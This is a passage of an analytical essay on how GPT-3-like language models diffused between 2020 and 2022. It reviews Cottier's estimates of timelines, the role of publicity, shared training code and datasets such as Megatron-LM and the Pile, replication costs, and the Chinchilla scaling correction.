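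A laboratory may believe that a bigger model would work better and still prefer to use its chips for something else. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from not having the idea. The evidence suggests only that both companies could probably have built such a model earlier, and that Google in particular seems not to have made it a priority. This applies only to a few rich laboratories. For developers in general, Cottier thinks the biggest obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by finding engineers with the right experience.

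### How early did GPT-3 come?

To judge how much difference OpenAI had made, Cottier estimated when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3. He combined three estimates and concluded that GPT-3 came 11 months early, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months.

He began with a chart of the compute used to train AI models over time, from the research group Epoch. He left out GPT-3 and later models and extended the trend line until it reached GPT-3's compute. The date depended heavily on which models he included. Using all the language models of the deep learning era, the line reached GPT-3's level in October 2021, 17 months after the paper. Using only the more recent language models, the delay was nine months. Three other versions, not limited to language models, gave delays of 22, 33 and 75 months. His weighted average was about 25 months.

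The models that use the most compute lie well above the average trend, often by a factor of ten. Cottier therefore also checked when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was July 2020, only two months after the paper. His third estimate, 12 months, comes from one remark by the researcher at the AI safety laboratory, who thought GPT-3 had probably pushed others in this direction about a year early.

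| Method | Months early | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the average trend in compute | 25 | 30% |
| Use the same trend, allowing for unusually expensive models | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months. The three estimates range from two to 25 months, so the result depends heavily on the weights, which Cottier chose by judgement. The method he trusted most suggests that GPT-3 was only two months early.

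Cottier's range is probably too narrow as well. He used the standard deviation of four of the five trend results, ten months, as the margin on either side of each estimate. For a bell-shaped distribution, that margin covers about two-thirds of cases, not 90%. Correcting this alone widens the combined range to about 1 to 21 months. His calculation also treats the first two estimates as independent, though he acknowledges that they share the same data. GPT-3 may have come a year or more earlier than expected, or hardly early at all.

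He then estimated that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and adjusted by intuition, lowering the figure because Turc had not found GPT-3 very surprising and because large laboratories had been increasingly interested in such models since 2018. He widened the range because he knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans. Six months is a reasonable guess, but the only direct evidence for it is a few people's recollections.

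### Would someone else have built it anyway?

Cottier doubts that multiple discovery played a significant part. He thinks that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken six months longer (again with a range of 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to develop a model with GPT-3's abilities. He took this number directly from his estimate of the speed-up, so it adds no evidence.

There are some signs that other developers were close to building a comparable model. DeepMind had begun scaling up before the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020. By then, OpenAI's paper on scaling had been public for four months, which Cottier considers just long enough for a well-prepared team to train and test a model. An OpenAI employee also told Toby Shevlane that it was stressful to hold back the GPT-3 paper when a competitor might publish first.

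No other developer announced a GPT-3-like model for a year after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimates that a year was more than enough to build one, so the projects that followed probably started after the paper came out. He also considered whether a competitor had a similar model ready in May 2020 but kept quiet to avoid looking like an imitator. He would have expected such a competitor to publish an improved version within about six months, and none did.

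DeepMind's conduct weakens this last argument. It had a finished model in December 2020 and did not publish it for a year, so outsiders can infer little about what laboratories have built from a lack of announcements. Irving's recollection is better evidence. If GPT-3 gave DeepMind a push, DeepMind would probably have built its model without OpenAI, but later.

### What the paper and the demonstrations gave away

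OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights because it thought the model was the hardest part for a malicious user to recreate. Shevlane reports that some AI researchers who worried about risk thought the paper was more dangerous than the weights, because it showed everyone that a great deal of compute and data could produce impressive abilities, and so sped up the whole field.

The argument is persuasive for people building models. Someone with GPT-3's weights could run it immediately, but would learn little about whether a model three times the size would be worth the money. The paper helped with that decision by reporting results for eight model sizes. Developers went on to build nine models without GPT-3's weights. The paper was of little help to people who only wanted to use such a model.

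The paper alone attracted little public attention. It was deliberately written to avoid hype, and OpenAI published it on 28 May 2020 without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. For more than six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak. They jumped after 11 July and peaked in the week of 19 July, when people with access to the API were posting demonstrations on Twitter. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July that mentioned GPT-3. The rate rose from almost nothing to about 900 every three hours, and the most popular tweets showed the model writing working computer code.

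OpenAI's API kept the weights private but let people see publicly what the model could do. The demonstrations may have mattered most to executives and investors, who were less likely than researchers to read a long technical paper. Google search data are consistent with interest spreading to countries where developers later built similar models. China had the highest share of searches for GPT-3, South Korea came second with about a third of China's share, and the United States was seventeenth. But most people in mainland China cannot use Google, so the people who searched there were an unusual group. Interest in a country also does not show what its companies decided.

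Cottier counts publicity among the main factors that sped up the spread of these models, but he could not separate its effect from that of the paper or of inside knowledge. Irving, for example, did not specify which of these had prompted DeepMind. The causes probably differed between companies. DeepMind already had a team working on the problem and needed little persuading, while a startup like AI21 Labs had to risk a large part of its money.

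### More builders, few independent users

None of the nine developers made its weights widely available. AI21 Labs and Inspur offered access only through APIs, and Naver built HyperCLOVA Studio, a tool that let people without programming skills try prompts. Rae and colleagues wrote that Gopher was intended for DeepMind's own researchers and that DeepMind would not release the model or its training data.

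The number of people who had built such a model also remained small. The core teams of all the models for which Cottier had an estimate added up to 73 people. Several of their employers, including Google, DeepMind and Microsoft, could probably have trained a GPT-3-like model before OpenAI's paper, so their models reflect their priorities more than any new ability. AI21 Labs is a clearer case of a newcomer gaining the ability. In April 2022, a university group that wanted to study the internals of a GPT-3-like model still had to train one itself or find a developer willing to share.

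## Which published methods, code and data sped up the next model?

Developers who built their own models got a design and a list of settings from OpenAI's paper. Other organisations had published software and text collections of the kind that OpenAI kept private. Cottier calls the combined effect a diffusion cascade. It begins with a closed model that only one developer knows how to make. Others then publish something that helps to build it, such as a software tool, a dataset, a smaller model of the same kind or more details of the method. Each publication makes the next model easier to build, and the developers of that model may publish something in turn. Eventually the model can be built by a group that could not have done it without this help, even though the original developer has released neither weights nor code.

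### From GPT-2's design to NVIDIA's code

One such chain starts with GPT-2. In September 2019, *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary et al., 2019) described a language model that the chip maker NVIDIA had trained. It closely resembled GPT-2 but had 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many. OpenAI did not release the weights of the full-size GPT-2 until November, so NVIDIA's researchers worked from the published design.

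The main obstacle was memory. During training, a chip has to store the weights and several running figures for each weight, and a model with billions of parameters no longer fitted on one chip. Earlier systems for splitting a model across chips required engineers to rewrite it and use special compilers. Shoeybi and colleagues split the model by adding only a few operations in PyTorch, a free and widely used machine-learning library. With their software, 512 chips working together each ran at 76% of the speed of a single chip working alone.

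NVIDIA published the code, also called Megatron-LM, but not the trained weights. This made commercial sense, since the code helps people train models on NVIDIA's chips, while free weights might have let some of them skip the training. One of the Brown University students who had rebuilt GPT-2 told Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could do it.

### How Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed divide the work

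OpenAI did not publish the software it had used to train GPT-3. Eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) explained how to train models as large as GPT-3 or larger in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, and added the methods to the public Megatron-LM code. They calculated that training GPT-3 on one V100, an NVIDIA chip of the time, would take about 288 years. The model's 350 gigabytes of weights also would not fit on one chip, since the largest held 80 gigabytes. Megatron-LM therefore divides the job among many chips in three ways at once.

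In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of every batch of text. The groups then combine the adjustments they calculated, so the copies stay identical. This saves time but not memory, because every group still needs room for the whole model.

Pipeline parallelism splits a network's layers into stages and puts each stage on a different chip, which passes its results to the next. If the whole batch went through at once, most chips would be idle at any given time, so the software divides the batch into microbatches and sends them through one after another. Some chips are still idle at the start and end of each batch. With p stages and m microbatches, this idle time equals (p − 1)/m of the time spent on useful computation.

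Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer between chips. Much of this arithmetic is multiplying an input X by a large table of weights A. The software cuts A into two blocks of columns, A₁ and A₂, so that one chip can compute XA₁ while another computes XA₂. It cuts the next table by rows to match, so each chip can continue with its own half until the chips add their results together. The chips have to combine results four times per layer for each microbatch, which is practical only over very fast connections, such as those between the eight chips in one server.

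Narayanan and colleagues tested the combination on a model of GPT-3's size with 1,536 A100 chips, the generation after the V100. Each copy of the model used 96 chips, with eight-way tensor parallelism within each server and a pipeline of 12 servers. Each of the 16 copies received 96 of the 1,536 text sequences in a batch, one per microbatch. By the formula, waiting adds 11/96, or about 11%, to the computing time. The researchers also found that giving each chip several small groups of layers shortened the wait but required more communication. At the speed they measured, training on 300 billion tokens would take 23 days.

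DeepSpeed, a free library from Microsoft, saves memory differently. In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of the model has a full set of the figures that training keeps for each weight. DeepSpeed's ZeRO method divides these figures among the chips. Its most thorough version, ZeRO-3, also divides the weights and fetches each part when a chip needs it. In NVIDIA's tests at GPT-3's size, Megatron-LM was 6% faster than ZeRO-3 on 384 chips and about three times as fast on 1,536, because ZeRO-3 moved more data between servers. But NVIDIA was testing its own product and used ZeRO-3 without tensor parallelism. Several developers combined the two tools.

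### Four models that reused the code

EleutherAI built its training software on both Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team had 96 chips in 12 servers. They fitted one copy of the model into each server, using two-way tensor parallelism and a four-stage pipeline, so the heaviest communication stayed inside it. Sid Black told Cottier that the tools were frustrating and slow to work with, but that Megatron-LM ran very fast and he was glad to have it. His experience suggests that the remark about the high-school student does not apply to models this large, although Cottier makes a similar claim about GPT-3.

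AI21 Labs used both tools for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and BigScience used both for BLOOM. For OPT-175B, Meta combined Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with its own system for dividing up the weights, which resembles ZeRO-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they also took the settings for the random starting weights from Megatron-LM, citing an NVIDIA script written for a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Partway through the run they switched to a newer version of Megatron-LM, which made training faster and more stable. They split their text into tokens with GPT-2's published tokenizer, so OPT-175B drew on GPT-2 directly as well as through NVIDIA's code.

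Cottier rates software tools as the most important driver of the cascade, at five out of five. Accumulated details from research papers get four, and smaller models and datasets get three each. Four developers used Megatron-LM, which shows that it was useful. Their use of it is weaker evidence that any of them would have failed without it, since Meta at least could have paid engineers to write something similar.

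### The Pile

OpenAI had described GPT-3's training data but not released it, so EleutherAI's volunteers assembled their own dataset, the Pile, in their spare time and without funding. It contains more than 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including web pages, medical papers, court opinions, patents, books, film subtitles, chat logs and computer code. Removing duplicates from the web pages alone took several days.

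Volunteers who wanted large language models to be open made the Pile dataset. AI21 Labs told Black and colleagues privately that it had used the Pile to train Jurassic-1, a closed model that it sold access to.

Reusing eight of the Pile's 22 parts, among them Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books and the patents, saved Meta the work of collecting that text, though it still had to do some of the preparation. Meta added news, stories and Reddit discussions from other collections. It left out some of the Pile's other parts because they made training unstable in tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and considered the rest unsuitable. Zhang and colleagues also found many duplicate documents in the Pile and advised later users to clean it again. Black and colleagues had trained on it as it was and had seen no harm from the repetition, but acknowledged that many other researchers had found that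 it did harm.

### How much time and money did publication save?

For all nine models in Cottier's case studies, the developers published the design and training settings. They released five of them without the training code, and outsiders could get the full training dataset only for GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier estimated how much some of these decisions saved or cost other developers.

| Item | Developer affected | Estimated effect | 90% range |
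|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's settings, published | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of total compute saved | 1 to 20% |
| GPT-3's settings, published | EleutherAI | Two weeks saved (detailed post) | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's settings, published | EleutherAI | One month saved (summary) | 0 to 3 months |
| GPT-3's training code, withheld | EleutherAI | Two months lost | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code, withheld | Meta | Two weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
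| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, unavailable | EleutherAI | Four weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |

Two rows give different estimates of the time that GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI. The estimate is two weeks in Cottier's detailed post and one month in the summary from Rethink Priorities. Both ranges include zero, so the settings may have saved no time.

Cottier based the 8% figure on two estimates of how much of a project's compute goes to finding good settings. A researcher at an industry laboratory told him perhaps 10%, and certainly between 1% and 30%. Cottier's own guess was 35%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own to get 16%, then halved the result because developers could have borrowed settings from other published models. For a project like OPT-175B, he estimates the saving at about $440,000, with a range from $68,000 to $1.6 million.

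EleutherAI used OpenAI's published settings as a guide when training a model with 20 billion parameters, because testing many settings on a model that large was impractical. OpenAI had not trained a GPT-3 of that size, so EleutherAI chose a learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, between the rates for OpenAI's models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Black and colleagues give this rate as 0.97 × 10^-5, which must be a misprint, since OpenAI's two rates were 1.0 × 10^-4 and 0.6 × 10^-4. Someone with only the paper might copy the mistake, but the code gives the actual setting. Black and colleagues also thought their settings were almost certainly not the best, because their network, data and tokens all differed from GPT-3's.

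Meta followed GPT-3's settings more loosely. It set the highest learning rate for OPT-175B at 1.2 × 10^-4, twice OpenAI's. The loss sometimes shot up during training, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue at a lower rate. It is unclear whether OpenAI's rate would have prevented this, but Meta still needed people who could diagnose a failing run, even with published settings to work from.

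The estimates for training code are probably the least certain. Cottier based the estimate of two months on EleutherAI's work on its code, which lasted more than a year, and the estimate of two weeks on Meta's training log, which covers about 11 weeks. Most of EleutherAI's contributors worked part-time, so two calendar months of their time is much less than two months of full-time work. Megatron-LM was also already public and did much of what OpenAI's code would have done. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that each company must design its training around its own somewhat different hardware, so OpenAI's code would have needed changes.

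### Did delaying publication slow others?

A developer can also publish everything but do it late. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before it published the paper, and that testing the model and writing the paper took about three of those months. By his estimate, OpenAI could have published four months sooner. DeepMind published its paper on Gopher 12 months after finishing the model, and Cottier estimates that nine of those months were avoidable.

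Caution was probably part of the reason both OpenAI and DeepMind published late. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed its paper partly out of concern about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most work, though he thought a few months hardly counted as a delay. Geoffrey Irving said that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier supposes that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper for the same reason, but Irving did not say so.

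Cottier thinks both delays slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much. This is plausible for GPT-3, because the paper prompted other developers to act and would probably have done so sooner if it had been published sooner. The delay may have set them back by less than four months, though, because OpenAI's paper on scaling came out during it, in January 2020, and news sometimes passes informally between laboratories.

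The case for Gopher is weaker. Five other developers announced GPT-3-like models while DeepMind was keeping Gopher secret, so they evidently did not need to know about it. They might still have benefited from its technical lessons, such as the trouble DeepMind had storing weights at low precision. Meta was probably already training OPT-175B when the Gopher paper appeared in December 2021, but could have used those lessons in its planning if DeepMind had published that spring.

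### DeepSeek's designs in later models

Developers were still building on each other's published designs in 2025 and 2026. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a sparse network with 671 billion parameters that uses about 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 specialised blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. It also compresses the information it keeps about earlier tokens, so it needs less memory to run.

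Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and described its architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot kept the compression method, raised the number of experts to 384 and halved the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another. It trained its own weights from scratch on 15.5 trillion tokens. In Cottier's terms this is incremental research, as Jurassic-1-Jumbo was, but Moonshot had more to work from than AI21 Labs did, because DeepSeek had published its weights along with the paper and other developers could study a working model.

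In September 2025, DeepSeek published another method, which reduces the computation needed to process long inputs by having the model attend to only a selection of the earlier tokens. Zhipu, also a Chinese company, used it in GLM-5, which came out less than five months later, in February 2026.

### Do leading laboratories gain anything?

Shared code and data may matter little at the frontier, because the leading laboratories have private equivalents. Cottier largely agrees. He is 90% confident that publishing training code for models like GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM, long after GPT-3, would speed up the top developers' later releases by no more than a month. DeepMind trained Gopher and Google trained PaLM with software from within their own corporate group, and neither needed Megatron-LM or the Pile.

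Meta is a partial exception, because it was one of the richest companies in the field and still used NVIDIA's code and EleutherAI's data. But it was trying to catch up with GPT-3, and Cottier estimates that even having OpenAI's training code would have saved it only about two weeks.

The objection is less convincing for new methods. GPT-3 had already given Google and DeepMind a reason to scale up, and the finding behind DeepMind's later Chinchilla model cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. A laboratory that had not made that discovery would benefit from it however good its private software, and laboratories training the largest models would save the most money. Cottier therefore puts insights about methods first and training code last when he ranks what developers should be careful about publishing.

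It is now harder to tell how much the leading laboratories borrow from others. Moonshot and Zhipu disclosed what they borrowed from DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders cannot check whether those models also use DeepSeek's methods.

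## What did replicating GPT-3 cost, and who could pay?

Published code and settings saved other developers some work, but they still had to pay for training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens needs 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists almost the same figure for GPT-3, and 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a 13-billion-parameter version that OpenAI trained on the same amount of text. GPT-3 took about 13.5 times as much compute as that version, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

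### From compute to money

Cottier used a simple formula for the compute budget B of a whole project:

B = K × Q × R × D / U

- Q is the compute of the final training run, in FLOP.
- R is the rental price of one operation on a chip running at full speed. In 2022 Google Cloud charged about $0.0026 for 10^15 operations on an NVIDIA A100, or roughly $2.90 an hour.
- D is the share of that price the developer actually pays. A one-year commitment brought it down to 0.63, and Cottier assumed 0.3 for developers who own their chips.
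- U is utilisation, the fraction of the chips' top speed that the developer achieves in training.
- K is the compute of the whole project divided by that of the final run. It covers experiments, failed attempts and tests.

For GPT-3, Q × R is about $816,000, so a developer with $1 million needs K × D / U to be about 1.2 or less. It could reach 1.2, at a cost of $980,000, by owning its chips (D = 0.3), running them at half their top speed (U = 0.5) and using half of all its compute for the final run (K = 2). Cottier thought only the top laboratories could manage this. Google, with PaLM, was the only developer he knew of that had reached 50% utilisation, and K = 2 leaves little room for mistakes.

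A budget of $10 million covers the project if K × D / U is 12 or less. A team could rent chips for a year (D = 0.63), run them at 30% of top speed (U = 0.3) and use four times as much compute on preparation and failures as on the final run (K = 5). K × D / U is then 10.5, and the project costs about $8.6 million. Cottier also worked out a case in between.

| Budget | K | D | U | Cost by the formula | Who could do it, in Cottier's judgement |
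|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 | 0.3 | 50% | $1.0 million | Only the top laboratories |
| $3 million | 4 | 0.35 | 40% | $2.9 million | A startup with at least $10 million and four engineers who each have a year's experience |
| $10 million | 5 | 0.63 | 30% | $8.6 million | Four people with two years' experience between them |

Experience here means full-time work on training language models with at least a billion parameters. In the summary from Rethink Priorities, the lowest budget is about $2 million (range $0.5 million to $5 million), and only three to seven laboratories could replicate GPT-3 with it. The range for the $10 million case is $3 million to $30 million. The two ranges overlap, so a team with $4 million can't tell from the formula whether it needs world-class engineers. Cottier was 70% confident that the general pattern was right. He acknowledged that utilisation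 does not rise in proportion to experience, and that the formula leaves out how long a project takes.

### What OpenAI and Meta probably spent

Neither OpenAI nor Meta published its costs, but Cottier estimated them. He used OPT-175B, Meta's deliberate copy of GPT-3, to estimate the cost of replication. The table gives his 90% ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
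| All compute for the project | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from the start to a trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

He assumed that a whole project takes about three times the compute of its final run, with a range of two to five. He based this partly on the view of a researcher at an industry lab, who thought preparation would almost certainly use at least as much compute as the final run and would not be shocked if a team learning from scratch used ten times as much. The core team includes people who built the model or tested its performance, but not those who studied its social effects.

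*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a cost of at least $4.6 million in cloud computing for GPT-3's final training run, just below the bottom of Cottier's range.

By Cottier's central estimates, the cost of the final training run fell by a factor of seven in two years. Most of the fall probably came from better chips. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, while Meta used the A100, which can be up to six times as efficient and cost about the same to rent when he compared them. Meta could also build on NVIDIA's improved Megatron-LM code. If the chips gave the full factor of six, better software and other factors would account for a further saving of less than 20%.

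The factor of seven is uncertain, and taking opposite ends of the two ranges gives anything from about 2 to 22. Zhang and colleagues also report that developing OPT-175B produced a seventh of GPT-3's carbon emissions, but this only weakly supports the cost estimate, because emissions depend on the source of the electricity as well as the amount.

### People cost less than chips, but how much less?

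Cottier estimated that the average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on labour, with a range of 3 to 81. He put the cost of labour at $1.7 million and the cost of collecting a raw dataset like GPT-3's at $660,000. The labour figure covers only salaries, not benefits or recruiting.

The labour estimate is probably too low. A ratio of 16 to 1 would put labour at about 6% of the total. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) priced the chips, energy and staff for the whole development of several leading models, and put research staff at 29% to 49% of the total, or 19% to 33% without the company shares they received. The newer study counted more kinds of pay and spread the price of the chips over their useful life, so the two calculations are not quite comparable, but staff were evidently a large expense.

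Replicating GPT-3 also required experienced people, and even a well-funded group couldn't train them quickly. Cottier thought a core team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more, including experience making training efficient and diagnosing failing runs. Few people outside the large laboratories had that experience in 2020.

### How DeepMind found a cheaper recipe

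All these figures assume that a developer copies GPT-3's size and amount of text. In March 2022, DeepMind showed that this combination wastes compute (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Its paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, examined how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more text. OpenAI's earlier scaling paper had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Most developers had followed this approach and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens.

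Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the size of the model. At each level the loss fell as the models got larger, then rose again because the largest ones were trained on too little text. As compute increased, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, one should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text.

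OpenAI's earlier experiments had led to a different conclusion, partly because of how its researchers set the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and models do best when this schedule ends with the training run. OpenAI's researchers used the same schedule for every model, so short runs did worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

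Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It scored 67.5% on the MMLU exams, 7.5 points more than Gopher, which was trained with the same amount of compute.

### Matching GPT-3 with a smaller model

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, which predicts the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

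L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text, because no model can predict the next word perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and by the limited amount of training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For GPT-3 the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 ≈ 2.00. The penalty for limited text (0.25) is about four times the penalty for limited model size (0.06), so OpenAI could have reached the same loss more cheaply with a smaller model and more text.

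Compute is 6 × N × D, so one per cent more parameters adds as much compute as one per cent more tokens. For a given loss, compute is therefore lowest when both changes reduce the loss by the same amount, which happens when α × A / N^α equals β × B / D^β. The two penalties must also add up to GPT-3's total of 0.31. Solving the two equations gives penalties of 0.14 for size and 0.17 for text, which correspond to about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. Training such a model takes 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used.

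Cottier estimated that this run would cost $290,000 (range $120,000 to $780,000) for a developer who owned the chips, or $960,000 at undiscounted cloud prices. Few people could have used the recipe in time to compete with Meta, whose OPT-175B appeared two months after DeepMind's paper.

Models with equal loss can differ in ability, but AlexaTM 20B gives the recipe some support. It was actually trained in roughly these proportions, and it beat GPT-3 on two language tests, SuperGLUE and SQuADv2.

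### A correction to the formula

The saving was probably less than a third. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 240 of DeepMind's training runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the colour. They refitted the formula to these results and got different constants. One reason was that DeepMind's paper rounded β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source files, which changes the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Another was that the fitting program stopped too early, as one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed.

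The same calculation with each set of constants gives the cheapest way to match GPT-3's predicted loss:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 15 billion | 1.2 trillion | 79 | 1.06 × 10^23 | 0.34 |
| Published, unrounded | 20 billion | 1.1 trillion | 52 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.41 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 19 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 0.61 |

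The last row is the most credible because it agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and with DeepMind's other two methods. The published formula conflicts with both. On the corrected figures, DeepMind's finding cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about 40%, not two-thirds. Cottier's cost estimates would rise in proportion, to about $530,000 on owned chips and $1.75 million in the cloud.

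The corrected constants are uncertain too, since they come from a chart and the standard error of B is more than half its value. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that researchers still widely use DeepMind's fitting method, although the starting points for its search are set by a rule of thumb. The practical advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original method in several ways and confirmed the advice.

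Later developers often used much more text than the rule recommends. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many per parameter as Chinchilla, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a developer who expects many users may prefer to spend more on training a small model that is cheap to run.

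### EleutherAI and its donated chips

EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 with almost no money. Volunteers founded the group for this purpose in July 2020, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). Most were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, and they worked together on a public chat server. Volunteers sometimes lost interest or delivered their work late, and the group paid no salaries to keep them.

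Google first lent EleutherAI some of its AI chips through a free programme for researchers, but not enough to train a model like GPT-3. The group built models with 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. CoreWeave, an American company that was starting a cloud computing business, then provided 96 A100 chips without charge. In return, it could test its hardware and learn what training large language models required. Sid Black told Cottier that the group spent none of its own money on computing for GPT-NeoX-20B, which it finished training in January 2022.

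Two people did most of the work, and the group used its compute efficiently. Black and colleagues kept each chip running at 117 trillion operations per second, 37.5% of its top speed, and spent about a third of their total compute on preparation. That makes K, the ratio of total compute to compute for the final training run, about 1.5, which is lower than Cottier assumed even for the top laboratories. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that the group had learned a great deal from its smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky".

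If EleutherAI could have kept up that efficiency on a model of GPT-3's size, the project would have cost about $3.3 million in undiscounted rent, according to the formula. But larger models are harder to train, and even at the same speed, the final run would have taken about 325 days on 96 chips. Cottier concluded that EleutherAI had run short of compute. One participant replied that the group had chosen to stop at 20 billion parameters. Both accounts can be true, because a group with a fixed number of borrowed chips may reasonably decide that most of a year is too long. Biderman described the project as "quite compute-constrained".

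GPT-NeoX-20B used less than a third of GPT-3's compute. Cottier estimated 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, although one passage in his study mistakenly gives it as three times GPT-3's. Black and colleagues' training details give a lower estimate. They trained the 20-billion-parameter model for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens, or 473 billion tokens in all. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 18% of GPT-3's compute.

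The team noticed a mistake in the network's design too late to afford restarting the run, though small experiments suggested that the mistake did no harm. They also could not afford to test GPT-3 properly through OpenAI's API, so they tested it only with prompts that contained no examples. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than GPT-3 at arithmetic, but Cottier judged it weaker overall.

He thought a group like EleutherAI could match GPT-3 by late 2022 using DeepMind's recipe, if it collected enough text. Collecting enough text was harder than he suggests. EleutherAI had already used its whole dataset, the Pile, and started a second pass through it to train GPT-NeoX-20B, and the recipe requires about twice as many tokens by the corrected formula.

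### Did builders need $10 million?

Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from the two years after GPT-3 came from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million, either alone or together with a university or a state body. The 13 models in his survey fit this description, though he had to guess about GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University built in 2022 with chips that Zhipu paid for. Cottier could not find out how much money Zhipu had, but he assumed that a company able to sponsor the whole training run probably had more than $10 million.

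Sponsors provided computing for two of these models, so their developers did not have to pay the full cost. French research agencies gave BigScience about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer to train BLOOM. In China, the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory supplied computing for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Cottier ranked sponsored compute second, after publicity, among the factors that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models. He also thought governments preferred to support an existing team because they would struggle to recruit one themselves.

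The $10 million threshold describes who built such models, but lack of money didn't necessarily stop everyone else. Cottier guessed that thousands of companies and most states could afford the compute, while only about ten developers had built a model. Naver had assets of about $13 billion, so the price was small for a company of that size. Lack of money explains why universities and volunteers fell short, but large companies that didn't build a GPT-3-like model more probably lacked a team or saw no reason to build one.

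Universities and government institutions later trained a few large models without a company. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 models of all kinds trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by the end of March 2024. Companies built 71 alone and six with universities, together 95% of the total. Universities built two on their own, and government institutions built the other two. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in the United Arab Emirates, used about 12 times GPT-3's compute to train Falcon-180B, so a state laboratory with enough money could build such a model by itself.

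### How many more builders appeared?

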